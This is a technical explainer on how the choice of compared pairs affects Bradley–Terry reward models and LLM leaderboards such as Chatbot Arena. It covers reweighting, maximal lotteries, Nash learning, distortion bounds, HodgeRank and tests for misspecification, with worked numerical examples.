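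Standard software can understate the uncertainty after reweighting. If the team enters the weights as counts, an ordinary logistic regression treats the data as 3,000 answers and reports a standard error of 0.054 for B's lead of 0.29. The correct figure, about 0.10, comes from the "sandwich" formula, which places the observed variability of the weighted errors between two copies of a matrix describing the curvature of the loss. The formula doesn't require the Bradley–Terry model to be true.

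Reweighting reduces the effective sample size much more when some pairs are rare. With 980 comparisons of A–B and 10 of each other pair, it falls to 45. Teams often cap large weights to limit this loss, but a cap also changes the target. Capping the weights so that no comparison counts more than 20 times as much as another raises the effective sample size to about 210, but it gives A–B 4.9 times the weight of each other pair. That is above the threshold of three, so A comes first again.

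### Chatbot Arena's estimator

Chiang and colleagues combined these methods in their 2024 design for Chatbot Arena. They chose a uniform target distribution over pairs of language models, divided each vote's loss by the probability of selecting its pair, and defined the models' true scores as those that minimize the loss under that target. They chose sandwich intervals over bootstrap intervals, which come from refitting the scores on many resampled datasets, because the sandwich intervals were narrower in large samples in a simulation. A model's reported rank was one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own.

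The platform, now called Arena, still weights its votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a July 2025 revision that weights battles inversely to how often they appear, to compensate for new models with few votes and retired models that can't collect more. The site had been using bootstrap intervals despite the 2024 paper's preference for another method, and the same revision replaced them with a closed formula that accounts for the weights. Arena acknowledged that weighting widened the intervals and would produce more ties. It now gives each model a unique rank based on its score, along with the range of ranks its interval allows. The company, then called LMArena, released the fitting code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank.

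Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, says that the site typically samples public models uniformly but may show new or leading models more often. It adds that weighting keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena uses. With many votes, this holds for a fixed set of models if every pair is compared. But the policy also requires a public model in every battle, so two unreleased models are never compared directly. A new model also can't be compared directly with one that Arena has already retired, although battles with retired models still count in the fit.

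Weights on pairs also don't correct for changes in who votes or what they ask. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into battles. These chats had longer and harder prompts and more coding. The new votes favored the model on the left and models from the same developer as the model that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit for each of these biases. The change in prompts remains, and it can alter the win probabilities, which reweighting treats as fixed.

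### What weighting cannot repair

Reweighting can't supply answers for a pair that nobody compared. If the compared pairs form a tree, such as A–B and B–C, reweighting doesn't change the limiting scores.

The team also has to know the selection probabilities, but when there are few candidates and many answers per pair, it can divide by each pair's observed share instead. This also handles votes removed after collection, provided they split the same way as those that remain. If annotators skip a pair mainly when they would have favored one side, no weight based on the pair alone can correct the result.

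Reweighting is harder for reward datasets because most responses appear only once. To make the data resemble samples from a new policy, each response would have to be weighted by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If the new policy makes each word of a 100-word response 5% more probable, the whole response becomes 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as probable, and a few such responses would dominate the fit. It is more practical to weight broad categories, such as style or source model, but this assumes that responses within a category are interchangeable.

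### Duplicates and near-duplicates

The scores still depend on the candidate set even after perfect weighting to a uniform target. Suppose the team adds five rewordings of A to the candidates in the example with a population of 100, and annotators treat them exactly like A. C is now one eighth of the candidates, below the crossing point of one seventh, so A overtakes B although every pair has equal weight and nobody's opinion has changed. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that copying a response many times is equivalent to sampling it more often.

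Duplicates are a practical concern for leaderboards because developers can enter several variants of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Arena before releasing Llama 4. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that copies can help a developer even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Each copy receives its own votes, which gives the developer another chance of a lucky score. If ten developers have equally good models and one of them enters five copies, its chance of coming first rises from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%.

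Hays and colleagues measured the effect in simulations that treated Arena's published January 2026 scores as the true scores. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. Gains were larger in categories with 30 or fewer votes per pair. This advantage would disappear with unlimited votes, unlike the reversal of A and B, so the simulations don't measure the effect of misspecification.

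Under their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, developers rank their own models. Each model then receives the lowest of its own fitted score and those of the models its developer ranked above it. With two copies of a model, the higher corrected score is always the fitted score of the copy ranked first, so adding the second copy gives the developer no extra chance of a high score. A developer that ranks its models wrongly can distort the leaderboard even with unlimited votes, so Hays and colleagues also propose a version that applies the correction only where confidence intervals overlap.

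For misspecified rewards, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. If A and its five rewordings share the weight of one response, the target is again uniform over three distinct responses and B comes first. The paper proves that, with this weighting, adding a near-duplicate barely changes the reward function. The reward function ranks responses by their average win rates, with opponents weighted by how distinctive they are.

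The proof assumes that annotators have similar rewards for responses that are close under the chosen distance, such as the distance between numerical representations of the texts. Two responses that differ only by the word "not" could break this assumption. The experiment used one prompt, with language models writing the answers and acting as annotators. Adding near-duplicates changed an ordinary neural reward model much more than a weighted one. This supports the theory but doesn't show how well the distance would work across thousands of prompts.

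### Averaging the win probabilities

A team that wants the Borda order can skip the Bradley–Terry fit, estimate each pair's win probability separately, and average these using the target's opponent weights. In the population of 100, equal weights put B first whether the team split its comparisons 800/100/100 or equally. The scores stay between 0 and 1, even for a response that never loses. They still depend on the candidate set and on duplicates, and the method needs at least one answer for every pair with positive weight.

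Holliday and colleagues show how to train a policy on such scores with IPO, which fits gaps between log probabilities to observed win shares by least squares. If annotators rank all the responses and the team samples pairs uniformly, the resulting policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability multiplied by the exponential of a constant times its Borda score. With unequal pair frequencies, IPO makes the same compromise as the Bradley–Terry fit, because the win shares generally don't add up along a chain.

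Borda-IPO avoids this by computing the Borda scores first and then fitting the policy to the differences between them. The difference between A and C always equals the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C, so a single policy can match all the differences exactly, and how often each pair appears in the second step no longer matters. How often each pair is compared can still affect the first step if the team adds up raw wins instead of averaging estimated win probabilities.

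### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

Another approach abandons scores altogether. The team builds a table of win probabilities, or trains a preference model that reads two responses and predicts which one people prefer. It then looks for a lottery, a probability distribution over responses, that no other lottery beats on average. Write M(i, j) for the margin of i over j, the share who prefer i minus the share who prefer j. A lottery π is maximal if, for every response j,

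Σᵢ π(i) × M(i, j) ≥ 0.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy toward this solution, usually with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each pick a response, and the player whose response people prefer wins. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy in this game.

In the population of 100, A beats both B and C, so a maximal lottery always chooses A. Pair frequencies don't change this result, provided the team estimates every win probability accurately. Inverse-probability weighting with a uniform target chooses B instead.

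The results still depend partly on how the data were collected. Holliday and colleagues' version treats a pair that nobody compared as an even split, so if the team never compared A with B, the two would tie and any mixture of them would be maximal. A Bradley–Terry fit would instead use the comparisons with C to put B 1.79 ahead of A. Pair frequencies can also matter again when a neural preference model has limited capacity or data, because fitting common pairs better can make it less accurate on rare ones.

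### Whether maximal lotteries satisfy independence

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends the method partly because it is independent of irrelevant alternatives "in a probabilistic sense". The qualification is important because adding a response can change the result. The old lottery stays maximal unless the new response beats it on average. With only A and B as candidates, A wins 55% to 45% and gets all the probability. Adding C from the population of 100 changes nothing, because C loses to A.

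Now suppose 300 annotators, of whom 55% still prefer A to B, rank a different third response C as follows.

| Ranking | Annotators |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 65 |
| B, C, A | 65 |
| C, A, B | 65 |
| C, B, A | 35 |
| B, A, C | 35 |
| A, C, B | 35 |

When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 55% to 45%, the only maximal lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Adding C has raised B's probability from zero to one third, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. The method therefore fails candidate-removal independence. It also fails Arrow's condition, because moving C to the bottom of everyone's ranking would return all the probability to A.

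The comparison between two given lotteries is still independent of other responses. The margin between them depends only on preferences among the responses they contain, so a lottery that always chooses A still beats one that always chooses B by 55% to 45% after C is added. Adding C does change which lottery is unbeaten. Maximal lotteries also handle exact duplicates well. If the team adds copies of A to this cycle, A and its copies share A's one-third probability, and B and C keep theirs.

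The method has a drawback that Bradley–Terry fits avoid: a response can lose probability by gaining support. In a three-way cycle, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 55% support, so the lottery gives each response one third. If A's support against B rises to 60%, A's probability falls to 25%, B's also falls to 25%, and C's rises to 50%. Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning can violate monotonicity in this way exactly when its penalty for leaving the reference policy is below a certain bound, while DPO never does. They also show that Nash learning on two batches in sequence can give a different policy if the team reverses their order, which doesn't happen with DPO.

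### How much average welfare each method can lose

Holliday and colleagues' axioms concern consistency, but a team may care more about how well the policy serves its users. Gölz and colleagues measure this by distortion, the highest average utility a policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case over populations. Each user's utility for a response is between 0 and 1, and the user prefers i to j with probability σ(k × (u(i) − u(j))). A larger k means more consistent choices. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

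L = (k/2) × (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ)

when there are many responses. If users choose a response of utility 1 over one of utility 0 in 99% of cases, k is about 4.6 and L is 2.34.

The guarantees below assume unlimited comparisons and a positive probability of selecting every pair.

| Setting | Bradley–Terry reward | Nash learning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, policy free to move | At most L², and at least about k when k is large | L |
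| Independent draws, policy kept near a different reference policy | Can grow exponentially with k | L |
| Responses in a pair drawn in a correlated way | No finite bound | L |

An example adapted from their proof shows how the exponential case arises. Suppose k is 4.6, 5% of users give response Y a utility of 1 and everything else 0, and the other 95% give Z a utility of 1, X about 0.22 and Y 0. X has an average utility of 0.21, about four times Y's 0.05, and users choose X over Y about 70% of the time. But Y beats Z 5.9% of the time, while X beats Z 5.0% of the time. If Z makes up more than about 96% of the draws, the fitted reward ranks Y above X.

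This does no harm if the policy can move to Z, which has the highest reward. But if the reference policy almost never produces Z and the trained policy must stay close to the reference, the choice is effectively between X and Y, and the reward favors Y. Nash learning also keeps the opponent close to the reference policy, so the direct preference for X over Y decides the outcome.

The example supports choosing opponents from the reference policy, since the damage comes from comparing responses mainly with a response that the policy can't produce. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two distributions match. They also warn that Arena's practice of showing new and highly ranked models more often could make its losses unbounded. That warning concerns an unweighted fit. If weighting restores a uniform target, the scores approach those from independent draws,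 and the bound of L² applies to the top-ranked model.

These are worst cases for a single prompt and don't predict the loss in an ordinary dataset. Nash learning also needs more data to approach its guarantee when some responses are rarely sampled, because its estimates of their win probabilities are noisy.

A policy that does well on average can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* therefore trains one policy that takes the user's group as an input. The policy reaches the bound L for every group in a list fixed in advance, with one comparison per user, though small groups require more data. In experiments with human coffee ratings and synthetic ratings from language models, the policy lowered distortion in every group tested.

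Neither weighting nor a maximal lottery can detect such groups without group labels or several answers from each user. In *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026) construct two populations with identical win probabilities for six language models. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the reverse order. In the second, every user's favorite is a, b or c. A leaderboard headed by those three models includes every user's favorite in the second population, but in the first, 40% of users rank the same three lowest. Haghtalab and colleagues ask each user for several comparisons to find out whether the same people reject all three.

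## Testing and reproducing a reward model

Reweighting and other estimators are worth using only if the choice of pairs has affected the reward, which a team can test. The easiest tests reuse existing comparisons, but the most informative one requires collecting more. Most of the tests need several judgments per pair and at least one loop in the comparison graph. A dataset with one comparison per prompt has neither, so the team first needs an audit sample, in which several annotators compare every pair of responses to each of a few hundred prompts.

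### Comparing fitted and observed win rates

The simplest test compares the fitted win probability of each pair with the share of annotators who actually preferred that response. Suppose a team collects 100 comparisons of each pair from the population of 100, and the answers match the population's win probabilities. The fit is then wrong by 12 percentage points on every pair. To judge whether chance could explain this, the team multiplies the average divergence between observed and fitted probabilities by twice the number of comparisons:

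2 × 300 × 0.039 ≈ 23.

If the Bradley–Terry model held, this statistic would approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time. With 10 comparisons per pair, the statistic would be 2.3, and the team would have no clear evidence of a problem.

The degrees of freedom equal the number of compared pairs, minus the number of responses, plus one. This is the number of independent loops in a connected comparison graph. Comparing all six pairs of four responses gives three degrees of freedom. If the compared pairs form a chain or a star, there are none, so the model always passes the test. In a very large dataset, the test rejects the model for errors too small to matter, so a report should give the size of the errors as well as the test result.

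Developers often check a neural reward model's calibration instead. They group comparisons by predicted probability and see whether the favored response wins at the predicted rate. This can hide the misfit completely. In the example, the fit gives A a 72% chance of beating C and B a 78% chance. Both pairs fall in the 70–80% group, where the average prediction is 75% and the favored response wins exactly 75% of the time. The balance condition for C guarantees that the two errors cancel. Checking each pair separately, or each combination of response types, reveals the errors.

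This test can't detect a bias that all annotators share, or the effect of N in Best-of-N data when the rejected responses are drawn independently.

### Measuring what no score can explain

HodgeRank measures how much of the data contradicts any single set of scores. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, treat the preferences as flows along the edges of the comparison graph. For the Bradley–Terry case, the flow from i to j is the log odds Y(i, j) that annotators prefer i. The method finds the scores s that minimize

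Σ w(i, j) × [s(i) − s(j) − Y(i, j)]²,

where w(i, j) is the weight of the pair. The remainder circulates around loops, and no change to the scores can reduce it. Jiang and colleagues call its size a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

For the population of 100, the log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A add up to 0.20 + 2.20 − 0.41 = 1.99. On a single triangle with equal weights, each edge's remainder is a third of that sum.

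| Pair | Log odds | Explained by scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.20 | −0.46 | 0.66 |
| B over C | 2.20 | 1.53 | 0.66 |
| C over A | −0.41 | −1.07 | 0.66 |

B scores 0.46 higher than A. The squared remainders make up 26% of the sum of the squared log odds, so even the best-fitting scores leave about a quarter of the variation unexplained. In the population where half the annotators choose at random, the figure is 4%. In the circular population, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, it is 100%, and all three scores are equal.

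Counting preference cycles is a cruder test. It would miss the problem in the population of 100, where majorities prefer A to both other responses and B to C, so there is no cycle. With only one judgment per pair, cycles can also appear when scores fit the preferences perfectly. If three responses have equal scores, each judgment is a coin flip, and the three judgments form a cycle a quarter of the time. A cycle count is therefore informative only if each pair has enough judgments to establish which response the majority prefers.

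Sampling error also leaves a remainder. The standard error of the 1.99 loop sum is 0.44 with 100 comparisons of each pair, but 1.4 with 10. The team can simulate answers from its fitted Bradley–Terry model, using the real number of comparisons for each pair, and check how often the simulated remainder is as large as the observed one. Pairs with unanimous answers need smoothing first, because their log odds are infinite.

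HodgeRank still depends on pair frequencies. Jiang and colleagues weight each pair by its number of comparisons, although they allow other weights. With weights of 800, 100 and 100, the same log odds put A above B by 0.08. A team should use its target weights in HodgeRank, just as it would in the Bradley–Terry fit.

For larger graphs, the method splits the remainder into inconsistency within triangles and inconsistency found only around longer loops. Jiang and colleagues suggest that if most of it is in triangles, closely ranked items may be in the wrong order while the broad ranking holds. For example, people might disagree about how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and how to rank caviar, foie gras and truffles, yet nearly all prefer the second group to the first. This is only a rule of thumb. If annotators have compared every pair, the longer-loop part is always zero, so it can't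 show which differences in rank are reliable.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends the idea to preference models that take the text of both responses as input. It proves that, under two assumptions, a preference function splits uniquely into a part based on a score and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every response. The average is over a uniform distribution of the responses it is compared with, so a different distribution would generally produce a different split.

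### Predicting comparisons the fit has not seen

A held-out test checks whether a single set of scores predicts new answers as well as the raw win rates do. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) fit a Bradley–Terry model to some comparisons and calculate its logistic loss on others. They then subtract the loss they get by predicting each pair's win rate from the first set of comparisons, and treat a positive difference as evidence of possible misspecification.

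They compared 20 language models on 80 questions in eight categories. For each question they used the original wording and four paraphrases, and had GPT-5 and the open evaluator M-Prometheus-14B judge every pair of models. The held-out difference was slightly negative in every setting they report, between −0.001 and −0.007. But three tests on the fitted data, including one based on HodgeRank, raised warnings in several categories. With GPT-5 as judge and all the data included, two categories had at least two warnings across the four diagnostics, and two more had one.

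The negative differences are weaker evidence of a good fit than they seem. Twenty models have 190 win rates but only 19 free score gaps, so the raw rates contain much more sampling error than the Bradley–Terry fit. With 25 independent comparisons per pair, that error would add about 0.02 to the expected loss of the raw rates and 0.002 to that of the fit. The test would therefore come out positive only if misfit added more than about 0.018 to the fit's loss. The misfit in the population of 100 adds 0.039, so this test would detect it, but it would miss one that added a third as much.

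Huang, Sun and Yang also propose discarding the question versions that produce the most cycles. With GPT-5 as judge, this left no category with more than one warning and brought the rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena. The filter is a reasonable way to remove noise when a judge changes its answer because a question is reworded. But if the cycles come from people who disagree, it removes evidence of the disagreement, and the remaining data fit the model better only because that evidence is gone. The researchers say that if the model is still misspecified, the result is a projection onto scores. They also warn that their tests can't detect a stable bias, such as a judge's preference for longer answers.

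Most reward datasets have no earlier win rate to use as a baseline, because each pair appears only once. A team can instead train a preference model that takes both responses as input and can predict cyclic preferences. If it predicts held-out comparisons better than the reward model does, a single score per response may be inadequate. A preference model that does no better may have had too little training data.

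### Changing the weights or removing a response

The tests so far measure how badly the model fits, but a small misfit may reverse the order of the responses even when a larger one would not. Refitting the model with different pair weights shows whether the order changes. In the population of 100, doubling the weight of A–B leaves B ahead, but quadrupling it puts A ahead. With many responses, a team can group them into types and quadruple the weight of each pair of types in turn.

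If the Bradley–Terry model holds, every weighting of the pairs estimates the same scores, so a difference between two fits with different weightings that is larger than sampling error is evidence of misspecification. Both fits use the same annotators' answers, so their errors are correlated. The simplest way to account for this is to resample the annotators many times, refit with both weightings each time, and measure the spread of the difference. For a neural reward model, each refit is a new training run with its own randomness, so the team also needs several seeds per weighting.

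This test, like any reweighting, gives no information about pairs that nobody compared, and it can't change the scores if the compared pairs form a tree.

Removing a response and refitting tests candidate-removal independence. Without C, A leads B by 0.20, but with 100 comparisons per pair the standard error is also 0.20, so the team couldn't tell whether the reversal was real. About 400 comparisons of A with B would bring the lead to two standard errors. Removing a response also discards indirect evidence about how the remaining responses compare, and may disconnect a sparse comparison graph. The test covers only responses in the candidate set, not ones a future generator might add.

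### Collecting the comparisons twice

The most direct test is to have the same annotators compare the same responses under two plans for allocating comparisons across pairs, fit a reward to each set of answers, and compare the score gaps. Suppose one team spreads 1,000 comparisons evenly over the three pairs, while another puts 80% of its 1,000 on A–B and 10% on each of the others. On average, the first team's reward will score B above A by 0.29, and the second team's will score A above B by 0.12. The difference of 0.41 is about three and a half standard errors.

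The test needs a control, because two reward models fitted to different answers always differ somewhat. The next table shows roughly how often two teams would disagree about whether A or B scores higher.

| Comparisons per team | Both spread evenly | Both put 80% on A–B | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 27% | 41% | 64% |
| 1,000 | Under 1% | 8% | 96% |
| 10,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Over 99% |

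As the data grow, teams that choose pairs by the same plan stop disagreeing, while teams with different plans disagree more. The team should repeat the comparison at two or three dataset sizes, because a single size can't show this pattern. Two plans can still agree because both leave out the same option. For example, if neither includes C, the rewards learned from both will rank A first.

### Evidence from public leaderboards

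Leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena use the same estimator but score language models instead of individual responses. Each model receives thousands of votes, so researchers can run tests that most reward datasets are too sparse to support.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, look for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every subset would take far too long, so they calculate how quickly the gap between two models would change if a given vote had slightly less weight. They then delete the votes with the largest effect and refit exactly on the rest. The refit confirms every change they report, but the search can miss others.

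Deleting two of 57,477 human votes, or 0.003%, moved GPT-4-1106-preview above GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have a large effect because a vote's influence is proportional to its prediction error. If a model's fitted probability of losing is 5%, a loss has 19 times the influence of a win.

Other leaderboards were less sensitive. Changing the top model required deleting 28 of 29,845 votes for image tasks and 61 of 24,469 for search. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions, it required deleting 92 of 3,355 expert votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that the questions and the annotators' expertise may explain the difference. Rankings based on human judgments were not consistently more or less sensitive than those based on AI judgments.

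This sensitivity is not evidence of misspecification. Suppose annotators compare only two responses, and one wins 5,001 times out of 10,000. Deleting three of its wins reverses the order because the two are almost tied, yet the Bradley–Terry model can't be misspecified with only one pair. In the population of 100, the model fits badly, but reversing B's lead under equal frequencies requires deleting about 7% of the comparisons. That is more than twice the share for the most robust leaderboard in the study. The deletion test shows whether a few answers decide the order, and a team has to test separately whether the comparison plan decides it.

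*The Leaderboard Illusion* examined how Chatbot Arena distributed its comparisons, using data on 2 million battles and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. In early 2025, the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with at most 3.3% for the startup Reka. The site listed 47 models as retired, but the paper found that it had cut the sampling of 205 to almost nothing without notice, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones.

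The researchers then simulated two consequences. In one simulation, four models had different strengths on two kinds of task, and users gradually moved from the first kind to the second. Removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking because that model had results only on the earlier tasks, and no weighting of pairs can make up for the missing later results. In the other simulation, several of seven models were ranked in the wrong order because the comparison graph was sparse. The outcomes were generated by a logistic model with known skill ratings, so the mistakes came from missing links and sampling error rather than misspecification.

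LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* confirms that the site deliberately showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. LMArena promises to mark retired models clearly. It also disputes several figures, including a claim that open models received only 8.8% of the data, and puts their share at 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about which models count as open. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports 8.9% for fully open-source models and another 29.7% for models with public weights, which together come close to LMArena's figure.

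The researchers and LMArena also disagreed about two identical copies of a model that scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlapped. The difference is therefore ordinary sampling error, but the order of the models in between was also uncertain. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since some of the researchers had submitted models for the AI company Cohere and LMArena was defending its own product.

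Neither side tested whether unequal sampling had changed the ranking through misspecification. Someone with the full set of votes could test this by refitting with equal pair weights and comparing the two rankings. Arena has since introduced weights of this kind, but rankings published before and after such a change also differ because of new votes and new models, so isolating the effect of the weights requires both fits to use the same votes.

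### Why two reward models disagree

Two reward models for the same task can differ for at least four reasons, which respond to different remedies.

- The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. More labels may not remove its effect, but averaging several runs reduces it.
- Sampling error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.
- A different group of annotators may have different preferences. Recruiting more people from the same population helps, while more answers from the same few people do not.
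- A different choice of pairs has a lasting effect if the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* trained reward models with five random seeds and otherwise identical settings. Their overall scores on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, varied by about 0.011, but their scores on the part that requires distinguishing subtle differences in preference varied by 0.072. A single training run is therefore weak evidence about how a reward model ranks two close responses, and these rankings are also the most likely to flip if the model is trained on a different set of comparisons.

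*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 pairs, then calculated the variance of their ten scores for each preferred response in four test sets. The variance ranged from 3 to 14, with an average above 4, so the scores typically differed by about two points. This probably overstates the disagreement that matters, because some of the variance may come from the models having different zero points. The variance of the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt would be a better measure.

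Sun and colleagues ran the largest experiment, training reward models in more than 12,000 runs. They varied the language model that wrote the responses, the dataset, the way of choosing pairs, the share of wrong labels (5% to 38%), the number of comparisons (5,000 to 40,000), the type of reward model and the seed. Bradley–Terry reward models did best when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. With more errors, less accuracy was lost by ordinary classifiers, which learn whether a response tends to win without using its opponent as input.

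The choice of pairs also had a large effect. Reward models trained on comparisons between the two middle-ranked of ten responses, instead of the best and worst, often did little to help select better responses. But the labels came from an existing reward model with logistic noise added, so the Bradley–Terry model held by construction. The experiment therefore shows that some pairs are much more useful for training than others when data is limited, but not whether a difference would remain with unlimited data. The researchers evaluated each reward model by the quality of the responses it selected, and two reward models can do equally well on that measure while ranking many responses differently.

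Differences between annotators can also cause errors that more data doesn't remove. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated AI judges that agree on the quality of each model but differ in how reliably they notice a gap. To get each judge's choice probabilities, they multiplied the true score difference by a factor specific to that judge, then applied the logistic function. When the fit ignored these factors, its 95% confidence intervals shrank around the wrong values as the data grew, so they contained the true score less and less often. Estimating a factor for each judge kept coverage near 95%.

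In that simulation, each judge was equally likely to compare any pair. The pooled fit therefore approaches the right order, because a better model has a higher average win probability with every judge, but the gaps between scores are wrong. The order can also be wrong if judges see different pairs. Suppose A, B and C have true scores of 1.2, 1.0 and 0. A judge who halves the gaps compares A with C, and a judge who doubles them compares B with C. The fit puts A 0.6 above C and B 2.0 above C, so B leads A by 1.4, although both judges consider A better. A test of two comparison plans therefore needs to assign annotators to pairs at random to separate the effect of the plan from the effect of the annotators.

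### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of the comparison graph, and no published study appears to have done so for a reward model trained on comparisons from people who disagree. The Best-of-N experiments changed how pairs were formed, but a single reward model supplied the labels. The three-color experiment changed the candidates and used a simulated population designed to produce a reversal.

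A suitable experiment would start by having many people compare every pair of responses to each prompt. The researchers would then draw training sets from these judgments under different plans. For example, one plan could sample all pairs equally often, another could compare the current policy's response with each of the others, and a third could put most comparisons on the closest pair. Each training set would have the same prompts, responses, annotators and number of comparisons. With five draws per plan and five seeds per draw, three plans would require training 75 reward models.

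The test would measure how often two reward models order a pair of responses differently on prompts that neither was trained on. Comparing models trained on the same draw shows the effect of the seed. Comparing different draws from one plan adds sampling error, and splitting the annotators into two groups adds differences between people. If models from different plans disagree more than all of these would explain, and still do as the training sets grow, the comparison graph is responsible.

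Researchers could begin with existing data such as CoVal, in which about 17 people ranked four responses to each prompt, giving around 100 implied comparisons per prompt. The main limitation is that one person's ranking can't contain a cycle, while their separate pairwise choices might, so rankings may understate the misfit in ordinary pairwise data. Collecting a smaller set of direct comparisons on some of the same prompts would show by how much.

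### What to publish

To repeat most of these tests, an outsider needs details that a list of chosen and rejected responses leaves out. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had to use scraped battles to estimate Chatbot Arena's sampling rates, and it recommends that the site regularly publish which models it tests, removes and samples against each other. A similar disclosure for a reward model would include the following.

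- The generators of the candidates, with model versions, prompts, sampling settings and filters, and the share of candidates from each.
- The number of candidates per prompt, N, the rule for picking the chosen and rejected responses, and the candidates that never entered a pair.
- The rule for selecting pairs, and the probability of each selected pair at the time of selection, which inverse-probability weighting requires.
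- The pairs that the team discarded, with the reason and any answers already given. If the team removed ties or low-agreement pairs, the remaining win rates describe only clearer cases.
- The number of wins for each side of every pair, with anonymous identifiers for the annotators. If each pair appears once, counts by type of response are the best substitute.
- The weight of each comparison in the loss, including any division by the number of pairs per prompt and any cap.
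- The target distribution of pairs, and whether the team chose it before seeing the answers.
- The seeds for selecting pairs and for training, the number of runs, and the spread of the score gaps between them.

Some developers can't release their prompts or responses for privacy or competitive reasons, but they can still publish response identifiers, types and win counts. With these, an outsider can fit one score per response or per type, compare fitted with observed win rates, run HodgeRank, and see how the scores change when pairs are reweighted or responses are removed. To check the neural reward model itself, the outsider also needs its scores for the same identifiers, which the developer can publish without releasing any text.
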